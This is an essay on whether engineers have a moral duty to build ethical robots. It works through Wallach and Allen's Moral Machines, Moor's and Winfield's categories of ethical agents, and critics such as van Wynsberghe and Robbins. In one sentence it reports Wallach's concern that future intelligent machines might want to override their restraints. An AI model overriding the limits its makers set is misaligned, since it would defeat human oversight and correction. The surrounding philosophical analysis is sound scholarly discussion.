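# Is there a moral duty to build ethical robots? Wallach and Allen's question and the arguments over it

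## What the question asks: ethical robots, moral agents and duties

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. It differs from the older field of computer ethics, which deals with what people do with their computers. An artificial moral agent (AMA), the field's central term, is a machine that weighs moral considerations in choosing what to do, without a human directing it in real time. The term comes from a 2000 paper by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. Much of the field's work concerns how engineers might build such a machine. That leaves open whether anyone ought to build one, and whether engineers who could build one but didn't would be failing in a duty.

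In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the Dartmouth philosopher James Moor asked whether we could ever teach robots right from wrong, and whether we could accept the consequences of not trying. The roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in an introductory book that robots cannot be ethical, but two years later he had changed his mind. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he asked whether we should build ethical robots if we can, and whether we must. In a video for the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot*, he asked whether we would be "morally compelled" to build even minimally ethical ones. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009) gives a qualified yes to whether the world needs artificial moral agents (AMAs).

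The duty, if there is one, falls on the people who build and deploy machines. How plausible it seems depends a good deal on what "ethical robot" means and how strongly "must" is meant, and writers differ on both.

### What counts as an ethical robot

Moor, who counts software as robots, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robotic jockeys that reduced the use of children in Qatar's camel races. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are devices that warn pilots when the ground is close and a cash machine that dispenses the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations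 and work out what to do, even where principles conflict. His only examples are Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent makes such judgments and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something), as normal adult humans do.

"Ethical" is not a word of praise in this scheme. Moor counts a home computer as an implicit unethical agent if a virus has made it send spam.

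The controversy begins at the line between implicit and explicit agents. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reserve the term AMA for explicit and full agents because no one disputes that designers should make machines safe and reliable. A kettle with a circuit-breaker is safe, but nothing inside it represents harm. They contrast it with a self-driving car that, when a crash is inevitable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number, on the principle that this maximises total happiness. The car's moral theory is crude, and they leave open whether anybody should build it, but they still count it as an explicit ethical agent within one narrow domain.

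Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, granted that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Winfield's own robot, for example, simulates the consequences of each action open to it and then chooses by harm-minimising rules that its makers wrote into it. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield concedes that the robot cannot choose how to behave or justify its decisions afterwards, and he calls it an "ethical zombie". He still classes it as an explicit ethical agent because it reasons about consequences. Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, a philosopher he consulted, was more guarded: the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, which is much less than choosing the right action all things considered. One could also call it an elaborate safety device. The label matters because a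 duty to build ethical robots is easy to meet if a robot like Winfield's is enough, and much harder if the machine has to handle conflicts between principles, as Moor's definition requires.

Moor recommends aiming for explicit ethical agents. He thinks full ethical agency is too ambitious a goal, at least for now, but that we should not settle for implicit agents.

### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

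Wallach and Allen make much the same distinctions using two dimensions instead of four categories. Autonomy is how much a machine can do without human oversight. Ethical sensitivity is how well it can detect morally relevant features of a situation and let them affect its choice. A machine low on both has what they call operational morality, which means its designers foresee the situations it will meet and fix acceptable behaviour in advance. Further along these dimensions is functional morality, where the machine has some capacity of its own to detect what matters morally and choose among its options accordingly. At the far end is full moral agency, the status of a being whom others can praise, blame and hold responsible. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen said that he and Wallach did not intend these as hard and fast distinctions.

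A hammer scores zero on both dimensions. Wallach told the magazine Yale Scientific that a thermostat is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace. But temperature is not a moral consideration. The thermostat cannot register that the flat is dangerously cold for a ninety-year-old tenant, so whatever morality it has belongs to the people who made it and set the dial.

A driverless train has much more autonomy but hardly more sensitivity. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) called the trains of their day "ethically oblivious" and asked whether we would want a train's control system to take into account that five workers stood on one track and a child on the other. It is not obvious that every such machine needs an answer. The reviewer of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that a lift is also a sort of robot train, but it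 never faces such a choice because its shaft keeps people out of the way. Where engineers can close off the environment, a machine may be quite autonomous and ethically blind without doing much harm.

In 2006, Allen and his co-authors described how a credit card company's computer blocked Allen's card after he had driven from Texas to California, because it flagged a purchase so far from home as suspicious. The program acted on its own and could not take into account that it might be stranding a driver. A present-day software agent built on a large language model, which sends messages, buys things or writes and runs code for a user, has far more autonomy within the permissions its user gives it. Its place on the other axis is harder to judge. Developers train such systems to decline some harmful requests and handle others with care, and the systems respond to situations for which no one wrote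 a specific rule. Formosa and Ryan allow that a neural network trained on ethical data, and able to adjust its behaviour to novel situations, is potentially an explicit ethical agent. By that standard, the software agent probably falls in the region of functional morality. Anyone who thinks an explicit agent must represent ethical principles and act because of them would want to know what goes on inside the network before agreeing.

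Wallach's own illustration of operational morality is a robot that cares for elderly people and has a patient who refuses to take her medication. Suppose it works in her home and brings her the evening tablets, and she says no. The designers can see this coming. They might have the robot remind her again after half an hour and call a nurse after a second refusal, and as long as that rule fits the case the moral judgment is theirs. But the tablet may be a mild painkiller that she feels she can do without, or it may be the drug that prevents a stroke. She may be lucid, or more confused than she was yesterday. She may ask the robot not to tell her daughter, who pays for it. Any of these could change what a good human carer would do, and the combinations soon outrun the designers' list. A robot that could tell which of them held, and choose accordingly, would have functional morality. It would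 not need to be conscious, and nobody would have to blame it for choosing badly. (Michael and Susan Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, have written a program for a close relative of this case.)

An engineer might reply that the robot should simply stop and fetch a human. Wallach and Allen consider this and wonder whether such a machine would be autonomous enough. Their reviewer thinks this confuses two questions, since a machine may be autonomous enough to do its job well without meeting the definition of an AMA. The reviewer seems right. If a robot that calls the nurse looks after the patient properly, its makers do not owe the patient a more sophisticated one just because it would qualify as an AMA.

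### How strong a duty, and on what condition

"We should build ethical robots" can express at least four different claims:

- Building them is permissible. A firm that gives the care robot moral capacities does nothing wrong by it.
- There is some reason to build them, which people may act on or not as they please.
- There is a pro tanto duty to build them: a real moral reason, such that failing to act on it is wrong unless stronger reasons stand on the other side.
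- There is a duty all things considered. Once the costs, risks and alternatives are on the scale, not building them is wrong.

Many ethicists say "prima facie" where others say "pro tanto". Allen and colleagues compare a prima facie duty to a soft constraint in software, which a program may stretch to pursue other goals. They compare an absolute duty to a hard constraint, which the program may never violate.

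The stronger of the four claims do not always imply the weaker ones. A person can have a pro tanto duty to do something that would be wrong on balance, as when someone has promised to return a borrowed knife and its owner has since become violent. One could therefore consistently hold that engineers have a pro tanto duty to build ethical robots but that, given the risks, it would be wrong to build them.

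Arguments for one claim also tend to be used to support another. Moor says that working out how to build an ethical robot would force us to get clearer about our own ethical theories. That gives philosophers a good reason to do the work, but those who prefer other work wrong nobody. Formosa and Ryan conclude that, all things considered, we have "strong reasons" to go on developing AMAs responsibly, but they stop short of accusing those who abstain. Winfield goes furthest. He explicitly accepts an ethical duty to try, and he judges that the benefits far outweigh the hazards. An objection to one claim can likewise be mistaken for an objection to another. Wynsberghe and Robbins, whom Formosa and Ryan are answering, hold that the motivations for developing moral machines fail under closer inspection. If they are right, the case for a duty fails, but it does not yet follow that building such machines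 is wrong.

A duty may also be conditional, such as "If you deploy autonomous robots among people, make them ethical." A firm can comply by giving the care robot the moral capacities it needs or by keeping it out of people's homes. If D stands for deploying the robot, E for making it ethical and O for "it ought to be that", the conditional duty is O(D → E). A firm that never deploys the robot fulfils this duty but would violate an unconditional one, O(E). Allen, Wallach and Smit lean towards the conditional version when they say that if there prove to be clear limits to our ability to develop or manage AMAs, we shall have to turn away from "a false reliance on autonomous systems" and towards more human intervention. A defender of the unconditional version has to show more, for instance that ethical machines would give people a benefit they have a claim to and cannot get any other way.

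Winfield's "if we can build ethical robots" concerns ability, so it isn't a condition of this kind. It reflects the familiar principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Once engineers can build ethical robots, the condition is met, and the demand to build them applies whether or not anybody meant to deploy robots.

It also matters whether the duty is to try or to succeed. Moor and Winfield both speak of trying, and Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, ask about a moral imperative "to try". A duty to try is easier to defend while no one knows how far the engineering can go. A laboratory that works honestly on the care robot for ten years and fails has met that duty. But the patient is no better off, and the laboratory's effort does not entitle anyone to put the failed robot in her kitchen. The conditional duty is stricter because whoever deploys the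 machine must have made it good enough. It need not be perfect, since, as Moor remarks, a robot that lacks common sense might still do well enough in a limited set of situations.

### Who owes it, and to whom

Engineers are the obvious candidates to bear the duty, especially if moral decision-making is, as Wallach told Yale Scientific, "a natural extension to engineering safety". But hundreds of engineers, in different companies and teams, may contribute to one machine, and Allen and colleagues warn that no single person or group may fully grasp how the whole will respond to new inputs. The programmer who wrote the care robot's speech module can hardly answer for what the robot does when the patient refuses a tablet. The firm that assembles and tests the robot and decides to sell it is better placed to answer, as is the care agency that sends it into the home.

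States have a role because firms and owners do not always want what the people around a machine need. The reviewer of *Moral Machines* gives an example from road transport. At the time of the review, trucks increasingly carried data recorders, but few private cars did. A fleet owner may want a record of how a driver behaved, while people who drive their own cars have little interest in collecting evidence against themselves. A care agency and a patient's family might similarly differ over a robot's records. Legislators, unlike individual engineers, can settle such questions for everyone.

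Allen starts from the principle that anyone we harm has a prima facie moral claim against us, which he expects utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists all to accept. On this view, builders owe the duty to anyone the machine may harm, whether or not that person bought it or agreed to its presence. That includes the patient and a visitor the robot might knock over. Allen adds that most machines now making harmful decisions lack even the means to take those harms into account. Allen, Wallach and Smit write that a machine that does harm in ignorance may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but that this does nothing to protect the people it might hurt.

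Engineers cannot owe it to a robot to build it. A duty owed to someone requires a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake, who would be wronged if the duty were not met. If nobody ever builds a care robot, no robot has missed out. By contrast, a woman who will need care in twenty years will be there whatever the engineers decide, and their decision may leave her worse off. If someone did build a conscious machine, its makers could then mistreat it. Formosa and Ryan compare this with having children, where the duty not to enslave them is a reason not to mistreat them but is not by itself a reason against having them. They also suggest that a conscious machine might be better off existing in an unjust world than not existing at all. Even if they are right, not building the machine would not wrong it, because it would never have existed.

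## Wallach and Allen's qualified yes

Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and of mind, came to machine ethics more or less by chance. A leading figure in artificial intelligence had compiled a list of topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. Allen told his interviewer that he had just been invited to write for an AI journal, so he took up the topic and recruited his colleague Gary Varner, who, unlike Allen, was an ethicist. They began with the technical question of whether anyone can compute what a moral theory such as Kant's or Bentham's requires.

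*Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*, which they published with Jason Zinser in 2000, was not encouraging. It argued that the consequences of any action are essentially limitless, so a machine that had to work them all out before acting would never act. It also proposed a test of whether an AMA had succeeded, adapted from Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one performed by a human and one by the machine, with all identifying details removed. If the judge picks out the machine more often than chance would predict, the machine fails. The three of them acknowledged that passing for a human may be too low a standard.

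In 2006 Allen and colleagues argued for building such machines on the grounds that new technologies would combine in ways nobody could foresee. Managing that complexity, they wrote, would require AMAs that could respect privacy, protect civil rights and further the welfare of others. They acknowledged that designing AMAs would not be easy, "but it's necessary and inevitable".

Calling AMAs both inevitable and necessary is awkward, because if they are inevitable, nobody needs a reason to build them. The argument makes more sense if "inevitable" refers to the spread of autonomous systems, which the paper describes as "coming whether we like it or not", and "necessary" refers to making those systems ethical. The argument of *Moral Machines*, which Wallach and Allen published three years later, is best read the same way.

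### The book's three questions

Wallach and Allen ask whether the world needs artificial moral agents (AMAs), whether people want computers making moral decisions, and how engineers and philosophers should design AMAs.

They answer yes to the first question, mostly for practical reasons. Software already helps to run the power grid, monitors financial transactions, makes medical diagnoses and is used in combat. Tony Beavers, who reviewed the book for Philosophy Now in 2009, quotes their prediction that within a few years "there will be a catastrophic incident" caused by a computer's decision made without human oversight. They argue that as systems become more autonomous, they increasingly need to evaluate their possible actions ethically before acting.

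The second question gets one short chapter, which Beavers describes as a brief digression. Allen's view is clearer in his New York Times essay, *The Future of Moral Machines*. Allen (2011) wrote that we want machines to do chores and errands "without our having to monitor them continuously". He thought prohibition might work in some areas, such as robot weapons, but could not stop autonomous robots from spreading into homes, public spaces and the care of the elderly. This is an indirect yes, because people want the errands done and the moral decisions come with them. Someone may still want a robot to do the shopping without wanting it to make moral choices on the way.

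Some evidence suggested that people would rather keep such choices for themselves. Allen and colleagues recounted that London first tested driverless Underground trains in 1964, but opposition from rail workers and doubts among passengers kept human drivers in charge of taking the trains through stations. Engineers insisted that the automatic trains were safer. Allen and colleagues felt sure that most passengers would still think some crises called for human judgment, and that some of those judgments would be ethical. This could be a reason either to give trains better judgment or to keep human drivers.

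Most of the book deals with the third question. In a top-down approach, designers try to turn an ethical theory into a program, while in a bottom-up approach the machine learns acceptable behaviour from experience, somewhat as a child does. Wallach and Allen think neither is likely to succeed alone. They recommend a hybrid modelled on Aristotle's virtue ethics, since he held that people acquire good dispositions by practice and can also reflect on them.

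### The argument in premises

Wallach and Allen do not lay out their case for AMAs as a formal proof. Put together from the 2006 paper, the book and what each author wrote around the same time, it runs roughly like this:

1. Computer systems already act without direct human oversight in ways that can harm people.
2. Their designers cannot foresee every situation in which these systems will have to act.
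3. In situations that nobody foresaw, such a system is safe only if it can weigh moral considerations itself.
4. Systems of this kind will go on spreading and gaining autonomy in any case.
5. Some moral capacity in such a system is better than none.
6. So the world needs AMAs, and work on them should begin now.

The book illustrates the first premise with the 2003 blackout in the United States, when software agents and control systems at power plants started shutdown procedures and left people almost no time to intervene. A smaller example is the credit card company's computer that stranded Allen at a filling station in California. Allen and colleagues also ask readers to imagine an automated medical system that refuses a life-saving operation to someone they love.

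The two real cases support different remedies, however. When Allen's card failed, he phoned the company, and a human agent listened to his story and removed the block. The system needed a person the customer could appeal to, and it already had one. The blackout happened too fast for that remedy, but the control systems may have needed better engineering for faults that spread from one plant to the next, rather than moral sensitivity. The blackout shows that human oversight can fail, but not that moral reasoning in the machine would have done better.

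The second premise is easier to defend. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach allowed that designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation and program a suitable response. He wanted explicit moral evaluation only in machines likely to face situations their designers could not anticipate. Allen's 2011 essay illustrates the problem with an engineer who puts a breathalyser between the key and the ignition, so that nobody over a set blood alcohol level can start the car. The rule is sensible, but it treats a driver who just wants to get home the same as one who had a couple of drinks with dinner and now has a four-year-old in the back seat who needs urgent medical attention. A more sensitive car might use live traffic data and actuarial tables to estimate the chance of an accident. It could then let the driver override the lock and record the override in a black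 box, as evidence that the driver had taken responsibility.

In Allen's example, the driver, not the car, decides whether the child's need outweighs the risk to other road users. Allen admits that the estimate only defers that question. The car is far from a robot that resolves moral dilemmas, though he offers it as a step towards machines that are "Not perfect" but better.

The third premise is the most important. Allen and colleagues hold that, to minimise harm, an autonomous system must be aware of possible harmful consequences and select its actions accordingly. Wallach called moral decision-making faculties a practical necessity for safety. The next section examines whether the "only if" in the third premise is too strong, and whether the spread of autonomy is as unstoppable as the fourth premise implies.

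Wallach and Allen sound more certain about the fifth premise in some places than in others. In 2010 Allen described it as a question that the book was meant to open, namely whether giving machines part of the human capacity for moral decision-making would be better than leaving them insensitive. In the closing chapter, he and Wallach state flatly that systems which rank their options by moral criteria are, all things considered, preferable to systems that ignore moral issues. Allen posted that passage in a 2011 online discussion of his essay at the National Humanities Center. In the same discussion, in *The Future of Moral Machines*, he drew an analogy with the board game Go. The best programs of the time played only at an advanced amateur level, but he thought they showed that methods can be serviceable even if they fall short of human judgment. (Programs have since beaten the best human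 players.) A weak Go program only loses games, so the analogy leaves out the danger that a robot with a partial grasp of morality may be trusted with decisions it cannot handle, a worry that belongs with the costs and risks discussed later.

The conclusion also varies in how much it demands. Wallach (2010), in the printed version of a talk given in December 2008, described the book as arguing for a need "to begin thinking right now" about robots that make moral decisions, which is much less demanding than building them. He also favored an early start because he thought moral propensities should be part of a complex system's foundations rather than an add-on, since future intelligent machines might want to override their restraints.

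### From "needed" to "owed"

The six steps don't include the claim that anyone would do wrong by failing to build an AMA. The world needs AMAs in the sense that they are necessary for a purpose, which here is having autonomous machines around without too much harm. A burglar can need a ladder in the same sense, without anyone having a duty to provide it. The need for AMAs creates a duty only if somebody owes it to somebody else to serve that purpose.

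The missing premise is roughly that people who put a machine to work among others must take reasonable precautions against its harming them. Hardly anyone would deny this, which may be why Wallach and Allen don't argue for it. Together with premises 2 and 3, it yields a duty, because if having the machine weigh moral considerations is the only adequate precaution in some setting, whoever puts it there owes people that precaution.

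Allen's principle, that anyone we harm has a prima facie moral claim against us, is close to this but not quite enough. It gives people a claim once they have been harmed, and a firm might hope to settle such claims with money. In the closing chapter, he and Wallach predict that companies producing intelligent machines will encourage no-fault insurance, which pays victims without anyone having to establish who was to blame. A firm that harmed people carelessly and paid promptly would have answered their claims in one sense, but it would still have wronged them if it could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost. The duty to build moral capacities into machines depends on the further claim that firms should prevent such harm.

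What follows is the conditional duty O(D → E), a duty to make the robot ethical if you deploy it. Wallach gives two ways to meet this duty when he says that we must either build moral faculties into autonomous robots or stop developing such robots for an ever wider range of activities, including weapons and domestic service.

The claim that deployment is inevitable matters more here than it first appears to. Suppose that anyone who keeps a dangerous dog ought to fence the garden. The owner can comply by putting up a fence or by giving up the dog, and she still has the second option even if she keeps the dog. She would have an unconditional duty to put up the fence only if she could not give up the dog. Similarly, the fact that people will deploy autonomous robots does not turn O(D → E) into the unconditional O(E). That would follow only if nobody could prevent deployment. Allen comes near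 to saying so when he writes that prohibitionists will not contain the spread of autonomous robots. If he is right, one of Wallach's two options is not really open.

Society as a whole may be unable to forgo such robots, but each firm still can. A care agency can decline to buy the robot even if all its competitors have one. Inevitability could at most support a duty shared by governments, research funders and the industry to see that somebody does the work.

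The strongest duty the argument supports for a particular builder or deployer is roughly this: whoever deploys a machine that acts without oversight, in settings its designers cannot fully foresee, owes it to the people the machine may harm to make it as morally sensitive as their safety requires. If nobody can yet build a machine that sensitive, the deployer must put a human back in control or keep the machine out of those settings. There is also a shared and rather vague duty, which other considerations can outweigh, to start the research in time.

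This is a reconstruction, but others have read Wallach and Allen similarly. *Artificial moral agents*, a review of the book, takes them to argue that we "should" give robots the ability to reason ethically where this is technologically possible. In the online discussion, a commenter on the law took them to claim that there is a responsibility to teach robots right from wrong. He understood this responsibility to fall mainly on designers and manufacturers, and he thought it misplaced. He argued that the main moral issue was how owners treat and manage their robots, since two machines of the same model may behave quite differently after a few weeks of learning in different homes. That is a fair correction for machines that go on learning after sale. It adds owners to those who bear the duty, but the firm still shares it because it chose to sell a machine whose character its customers would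 shape.

### What the yes leaves open

Wallach and Allen hedge their answer in several ways, and the hedges make the duty easier to meet than the word "moral" suggests.

The main qualification is that a machine need only behave as if it were moral. Allen and colleagues deferred the question whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and set engineers the task of getting artificial agents "to act as if they were moral agents". They disagreed among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind, but thought the disagreement made no difference to the task. Beavers quotes a similar claim from Wallach and Allen's book, that "functional equivalence of behavior" is all that can possibly matter for the practical business of designing artificial moral agents.

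They also expect progress to be gradual. Wallach wanted machines to make explicit ethical decisions only "in very limited areas" at first. In 2011 Allen thought that technology already available, or likely within five to ten years, could make autonomous agents better at adjusting their actions to human norms. He still expected a responsible, sober human to supervise intelligent cars during that period.

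In the epilogue, *(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics*, Wallach and Allen report that top-down theorising proved computationally unworkable for real-time decisions, and they doubt that ethics reduces to one consistent principle or set of laws. Allen compares moral theory to physics and the moral agent to a baseball outfielder, who can catch the ball without knowing any physics. The theory may be more useful afterwards, for examining what went wrong and adjusting the next attempt.

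The philosopher Jonathan Dancy pressed Allen on this point in the online discussion. Dancy is a particularist, who thinks no general principles settle what is right, because a feature that counts in favour of one action may count for nothing in a slightly different case. He objected that a machine needs to respond appropriately to new situations, whether or not the considerations at stake are moral, rather than follow moral principles. He added that we have no idea how to make machines follow principles in the right way and should not be trying. Allen agreed with much of this, and was willing to treat a principle such as maximising overall well-being as a rule of thumb, something that mattered in one case and so might matter in the next. But he said he would need to see a much more detailed case about the risks before he was persuaded that people shouldn't attempt even a limited AMA.

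That reply places the burden of proof on those who would hold back. This is reasonable for a researcher choosing what to work on, since little harm can come of trying. But when a firm is about to put the machine in someone's kitchen, engineering practice usually requires the firm to show that the machine is safe.

Finally, neither Allen and his co-authors nor Wallach explains how anyone would recognise that it was time to increase human intervention or stop extending autonomous systems. How many failed attempts or accidents should convince a developer that the machine will never be good enough? Without an answer, developers could treat the duty as a licence to keep trying.

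### Contradiction in terms, or abdication of responsibility?

Some critics thought the phrase "moral machine" absurd, and others thought it dangerous. Allen and Wallach put both charges, "contradiction in terms" and "abdication of human responsibility", in the title of their 2012 chapter. They had already answered both in their book and in what Allen said and wrote in the two years after it.

The first objection, as Allen reported it in 2011, is that machines do only what people tell them to do. A robot that robs a bar does so because someone built or instructed it to. On this view, morality concerns only creatures who are free to do wrong and must overcome the urge to do it. Allen conceded much of this, agreeing that full moral agency remained science fiction and that a driverless car was autonomous "in the engineer's sense, not the philosopher's". But the car still selects among options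 that affect people. Allen had also written in 2010 that viewing morality as a struggle between selfish inclination and duty assumes a psychology that an artificial agent may not have.

In the closing chapter, Wallach and Allen compare AMAs with chess computers, which can win tournaments though they never get the credit. The comparison doesn't refute critics who insist that only free beings can be moral, and it isn't meant to. Those critics may call the machine something else, but the people near it will still need protection, and that need is enough for the argument about duty.

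The second charge is harder to answer. Wallach and Allen grant that calling a machine a moral agent might tempt people to "pass the buck" when something goes wrong. They answer that one party's agency does not cancel another's responsibility. If you hire a contract killer, you cannot plead that he should have applied his own ethical standards. The comparison works for intended harm, and a machine that cannot be blamed leaves even more of the blame with people. Cases in which no one intended the harm are more difficult. Wallach and Allen cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article on the problem of "many hands" and note how many people contribute to one complex system. They also recall how much time and money it took to trace the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to a few small O-rings. Finding the person responsible would be even harder with a more autonomous machine.

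They also predict that companies may promote an independent legal status for intelligent machines, like that of corporations, to limit their own obligations. This rather undercuts their assurance that the slope is less slippery than it looks, because even if one step doesn't logically lead to the next, large firms will, by Wallach and Allen's own account, have an interest in taking it.

In another reply, in 2010, Allen suggested that the phrase "artificial moral agent" sets up a kind of dissonance that might remind users not to overestimate the machine. He gave no evidence for this, and elsewhere in the interview he gave some reason to doubt it. Discussing Kismet, a robot whose face mimics emotions, he warned that people who see it look sad in response to their own sadness may assume it has more empathy than it does. If a robot's face can mislead people in this way, the word "artificial"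 seems a weak safeguard.

The rest of the closing chapter concerns dangers and public policy. It begins with headlines from an imagined future, including one about robots marching on Washington for civil rights, and then discusses machines with superhuman intelligence, legal liability and the regulation of research. Wallach and Allen leave robot rights and the punishment of robots to a later age, but they regard liability as tricky but manageable. They cite Peter Norvig of Google, who imagined that robots drive half the cars on American highways and that deaths fall from about 42,000 a year to 31,000. The manufacturers might be rewarded for the 11,000 lives saved, or they might face ten thousand lawsuits over people their cars killed. Wallach and Allen reply that makers of new drugs already face this problem, and that laws, insurance and precedent protect industries from frivolous claims.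 Their answer covers the lawsuits without merit. The example also raises a question for anyone who thinks firms have a duty to build safer machines, because a firm that must pay for every death its cars cause, and gains nothing from the deaths they prevent, has a reason not to sell them.

### Later views

Neither author seems to have withdrawn the yes, but their expectations of a moral machine have shifted. In 2016 Wallach still held that engineers could build machines that factor moral considerations into their choices, particularly within a very limited context. But he said that explicit moral judgment across many contexts would take a full understanding of each situation, and so would require consciousness and other capacities that nobody knew how to build. This narrows the duty considerably. A robot that dispenses tablets and handles refusals might fall within present abilities, while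 a household companion that has to cope with whatever happens in a family home would not.

By 2022, some systems had learned about morality from text. Wallach co-hosted a Carnegie Council podcast, *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines?*, with Allen as guest, and the conversation covered one such system, Delphi. This neural network responded to users' typed descriptions of situations with verdicts such as "it's okay" or "it's wrong". Its makers had trained it on much narrower data than the general language model GPT-3, hoping for more appropriate answers. Allen had written about Delphi a month earlier in an article titled *Money can't buy you morality*. In the book's terms, Delphi is a bottom-up system, though it judges descriptions and does not act.

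The largest change is in *Moral machines: From value alignment to embodied virtue*, a chapter that Wallach wrote with the philosopher Shannon Vallor. They observe that putting norms and values into computers, once a subject of philosophical reflection, is now an engineering challenge. They then criticise the "value alignment" approach to superintelligent AI, which tries to make such a system's goals match human values. Researchers who take this approach tend to work with notions that suit computers, such as utility functions and preferences, and Wallach and Vallor argue that these have no intrinsic ethical significance. They ask what is lost when engineers leave out the properly ethical concepts, and their title points to virtue as the alternative.

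The 2009 book had already taken virtue ethics as a model, but only as a means of getting acceptable behaviour. The two positions are compatible if the first concerns machines of limited ability and the second concerns machines at least as capable as people. On that reading, the duty grows with the machine's abilities. A firm that sells a medicine-dispensing robot would owe its patients good conduct in a narrow range of cases. A laboratory that built something with human-level abilities would owe the rest of us a machine with something like good character, though nobody yet knows how to make one.

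## Whether growing autonomy makes ethical robots necessary

Wallach and Allen's argument depends on the claim that, in situations nobody foresaw, an autonomous machine is safe only if it can weigh moral considerations itself. If a guard rail, a locked door or a human supervisor would protect people just as well, nobody owes them a machine with that capacity. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building such agents and found all of them inadequate. Four of those reasons bear on necessity: that artificial moral agents are inevitable, that they will prevent harm, that the public will trust them, and that they will stop people from using machines for bad ends.

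Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) addressed the reasons one by one in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. They wrote their answers separately and often contradict one another. One of them, Winfield, sides with the critics on several points. Formosa and Ryan replied in 2021 with a more unified case for using AMAs in some settings and not in others.

### Safety and what lies beyond it

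Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add to the usual definition of an AMA the condition that its moral reasoning must aim at "going beyond safety and security decisions". A sensor that stops a lift door from closing on someone is therefore not a step towards an AMA, and neither is a much more sophisticated device for avoiding collisions.

The addition lets them put a dilemma to machine ethicists. If the purpose of moral capacities is to stop robots from hurting people, the subject is safety, and the product should be called a "safe robot". If the purpose is something else, machine ethicists should say what it is and why anyone needs it. The name matters because buyers who hear the word "moral" may suppose that the robot cares about them, and that belief could help sell it. The philosopher Erica Neely, one of Poulsen's co-authors, finds this puzzling, since Kantian ethics and most other theories don't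 require an agent to have feelings. She is right about the theories, but few people buying a care robot will be thinking about them.

Two of her co-authors dispute the distinction between safety and morality. Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, thinks the argument is "over semantics", because the machine may do the same thing whichever label it carries. Winfield imagines a child about to walk into a hole in the pavement while looking at her phone. He argues that someone who stops her keeps her safe and also does something good, because the act expresses care for her. He concedes that robots have no intentions, but says an AMA embodies the good intentions of its designers. But the guard on a lawn mower also embodies its designers' good intentions, so if those are the intentions that count, they can't be what separates an AMA from any other carefully made machine.

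Formosa and Ryan quote the same definition but classify machines differently, by whether they represent ethical considerations and act on them. Their pedestrian-counting car, for example, considers only people's safety, so on a strict reading of van Wynsberghe and Robbins it is not an AMA. Formosa and Ryan classify it as a crude AMA because it has to decide whose safety comes first.

On the strict reading, the claim that a machine can be safe only if it is an AMA is close to a contradiction, because whatever makes the machine safe doesn't count as moral. On Formosa and Ryan's reading, the claim raises the real question of whether some ways of protecting people require a machine to weigh one person's claims against another's. Their reading suits a discussion of duty better, because people's claim to protection doesn't depend on what we call the mechanism that protects them.

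### Inevitability

Robots were moving into hospitals, care homes and armies when van Wynsberghe and Robbins wrote. They cite industry figures showing that sales of professional service robots rose by a quarter in 2015, to 41,060. They accept that robots will keep entering such places but deny that the robots must therefore become artificial moral agents.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins first dispute a claim by Matthias Scheutz, who works on robots with moral competence. Scheutz holds that any ordinary situation can become morally charged if a robot's action or inaction might harm someone. They reply that this would cover industrial robots, which have already killed people. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, it would also cover every television, fridge and alarm clock with an internet connection. Nobody thinks all of these need moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan agree, and say that a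 toaster only has to work safely, but they point out that it doesn't follow that no machine needs moral reasoning.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's more important point is that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, so its trainers make sure it is gentle and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that analyzes emergency calls, estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. A life may depend on the estimate, but the human operator decides what to do with it. Corti's design also involves moral decisions, such as how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one heart attack, but people can deliberate about those in advance.

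Fabio Fossa, a philosopher who contributed to Poulsen and colleagues' paper, replies that a machine's task determines whether it has a moral role. If a job requires moral agency when a person does it, a machine that takes over the whole job also takes over the moral part. Corti avoids this only because it does part of the job. A system that automated the entire emergency service would have to do everything the operators now do, including the parts that require moral judgment.

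Fossa sees three options when a machine could take over a morally demanding task. Society can forbid the machine, build it with no moral sensitivity, or build it with some. He prefers the last. He also considers a machine that stops whenever a moral question comes up, but thinks it would lose much of its appeal because it would no longer be autonomous. This is a good argument against automating such a task while ignoring its moral part, but a weaker one for automating the task at all. Fossa himself says that a human decision always comes first, and he sets prohibition aside because it would be naive to expect people to make that decision on purely moral grounds. His prediction may be accurate, but it doesn't excuse the people who make the decision.

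His co-authors disagree about what is inevitable, or whether anything is:

- Winfield says flatly that explicit AMAs are not. In 2019 he knew of only a handful, all of them laboratory prototypes.
- The Andersons think that autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically are on their way, and that this makes the need for machine ethics inevitable. They would still keep humans in charge wherever people disagree about the right thing to do.
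- Neely thinks curiosity will carry people all the way to general-purpose AI whether or not it is a good idea, and she finds it implausible that they would stop partway.
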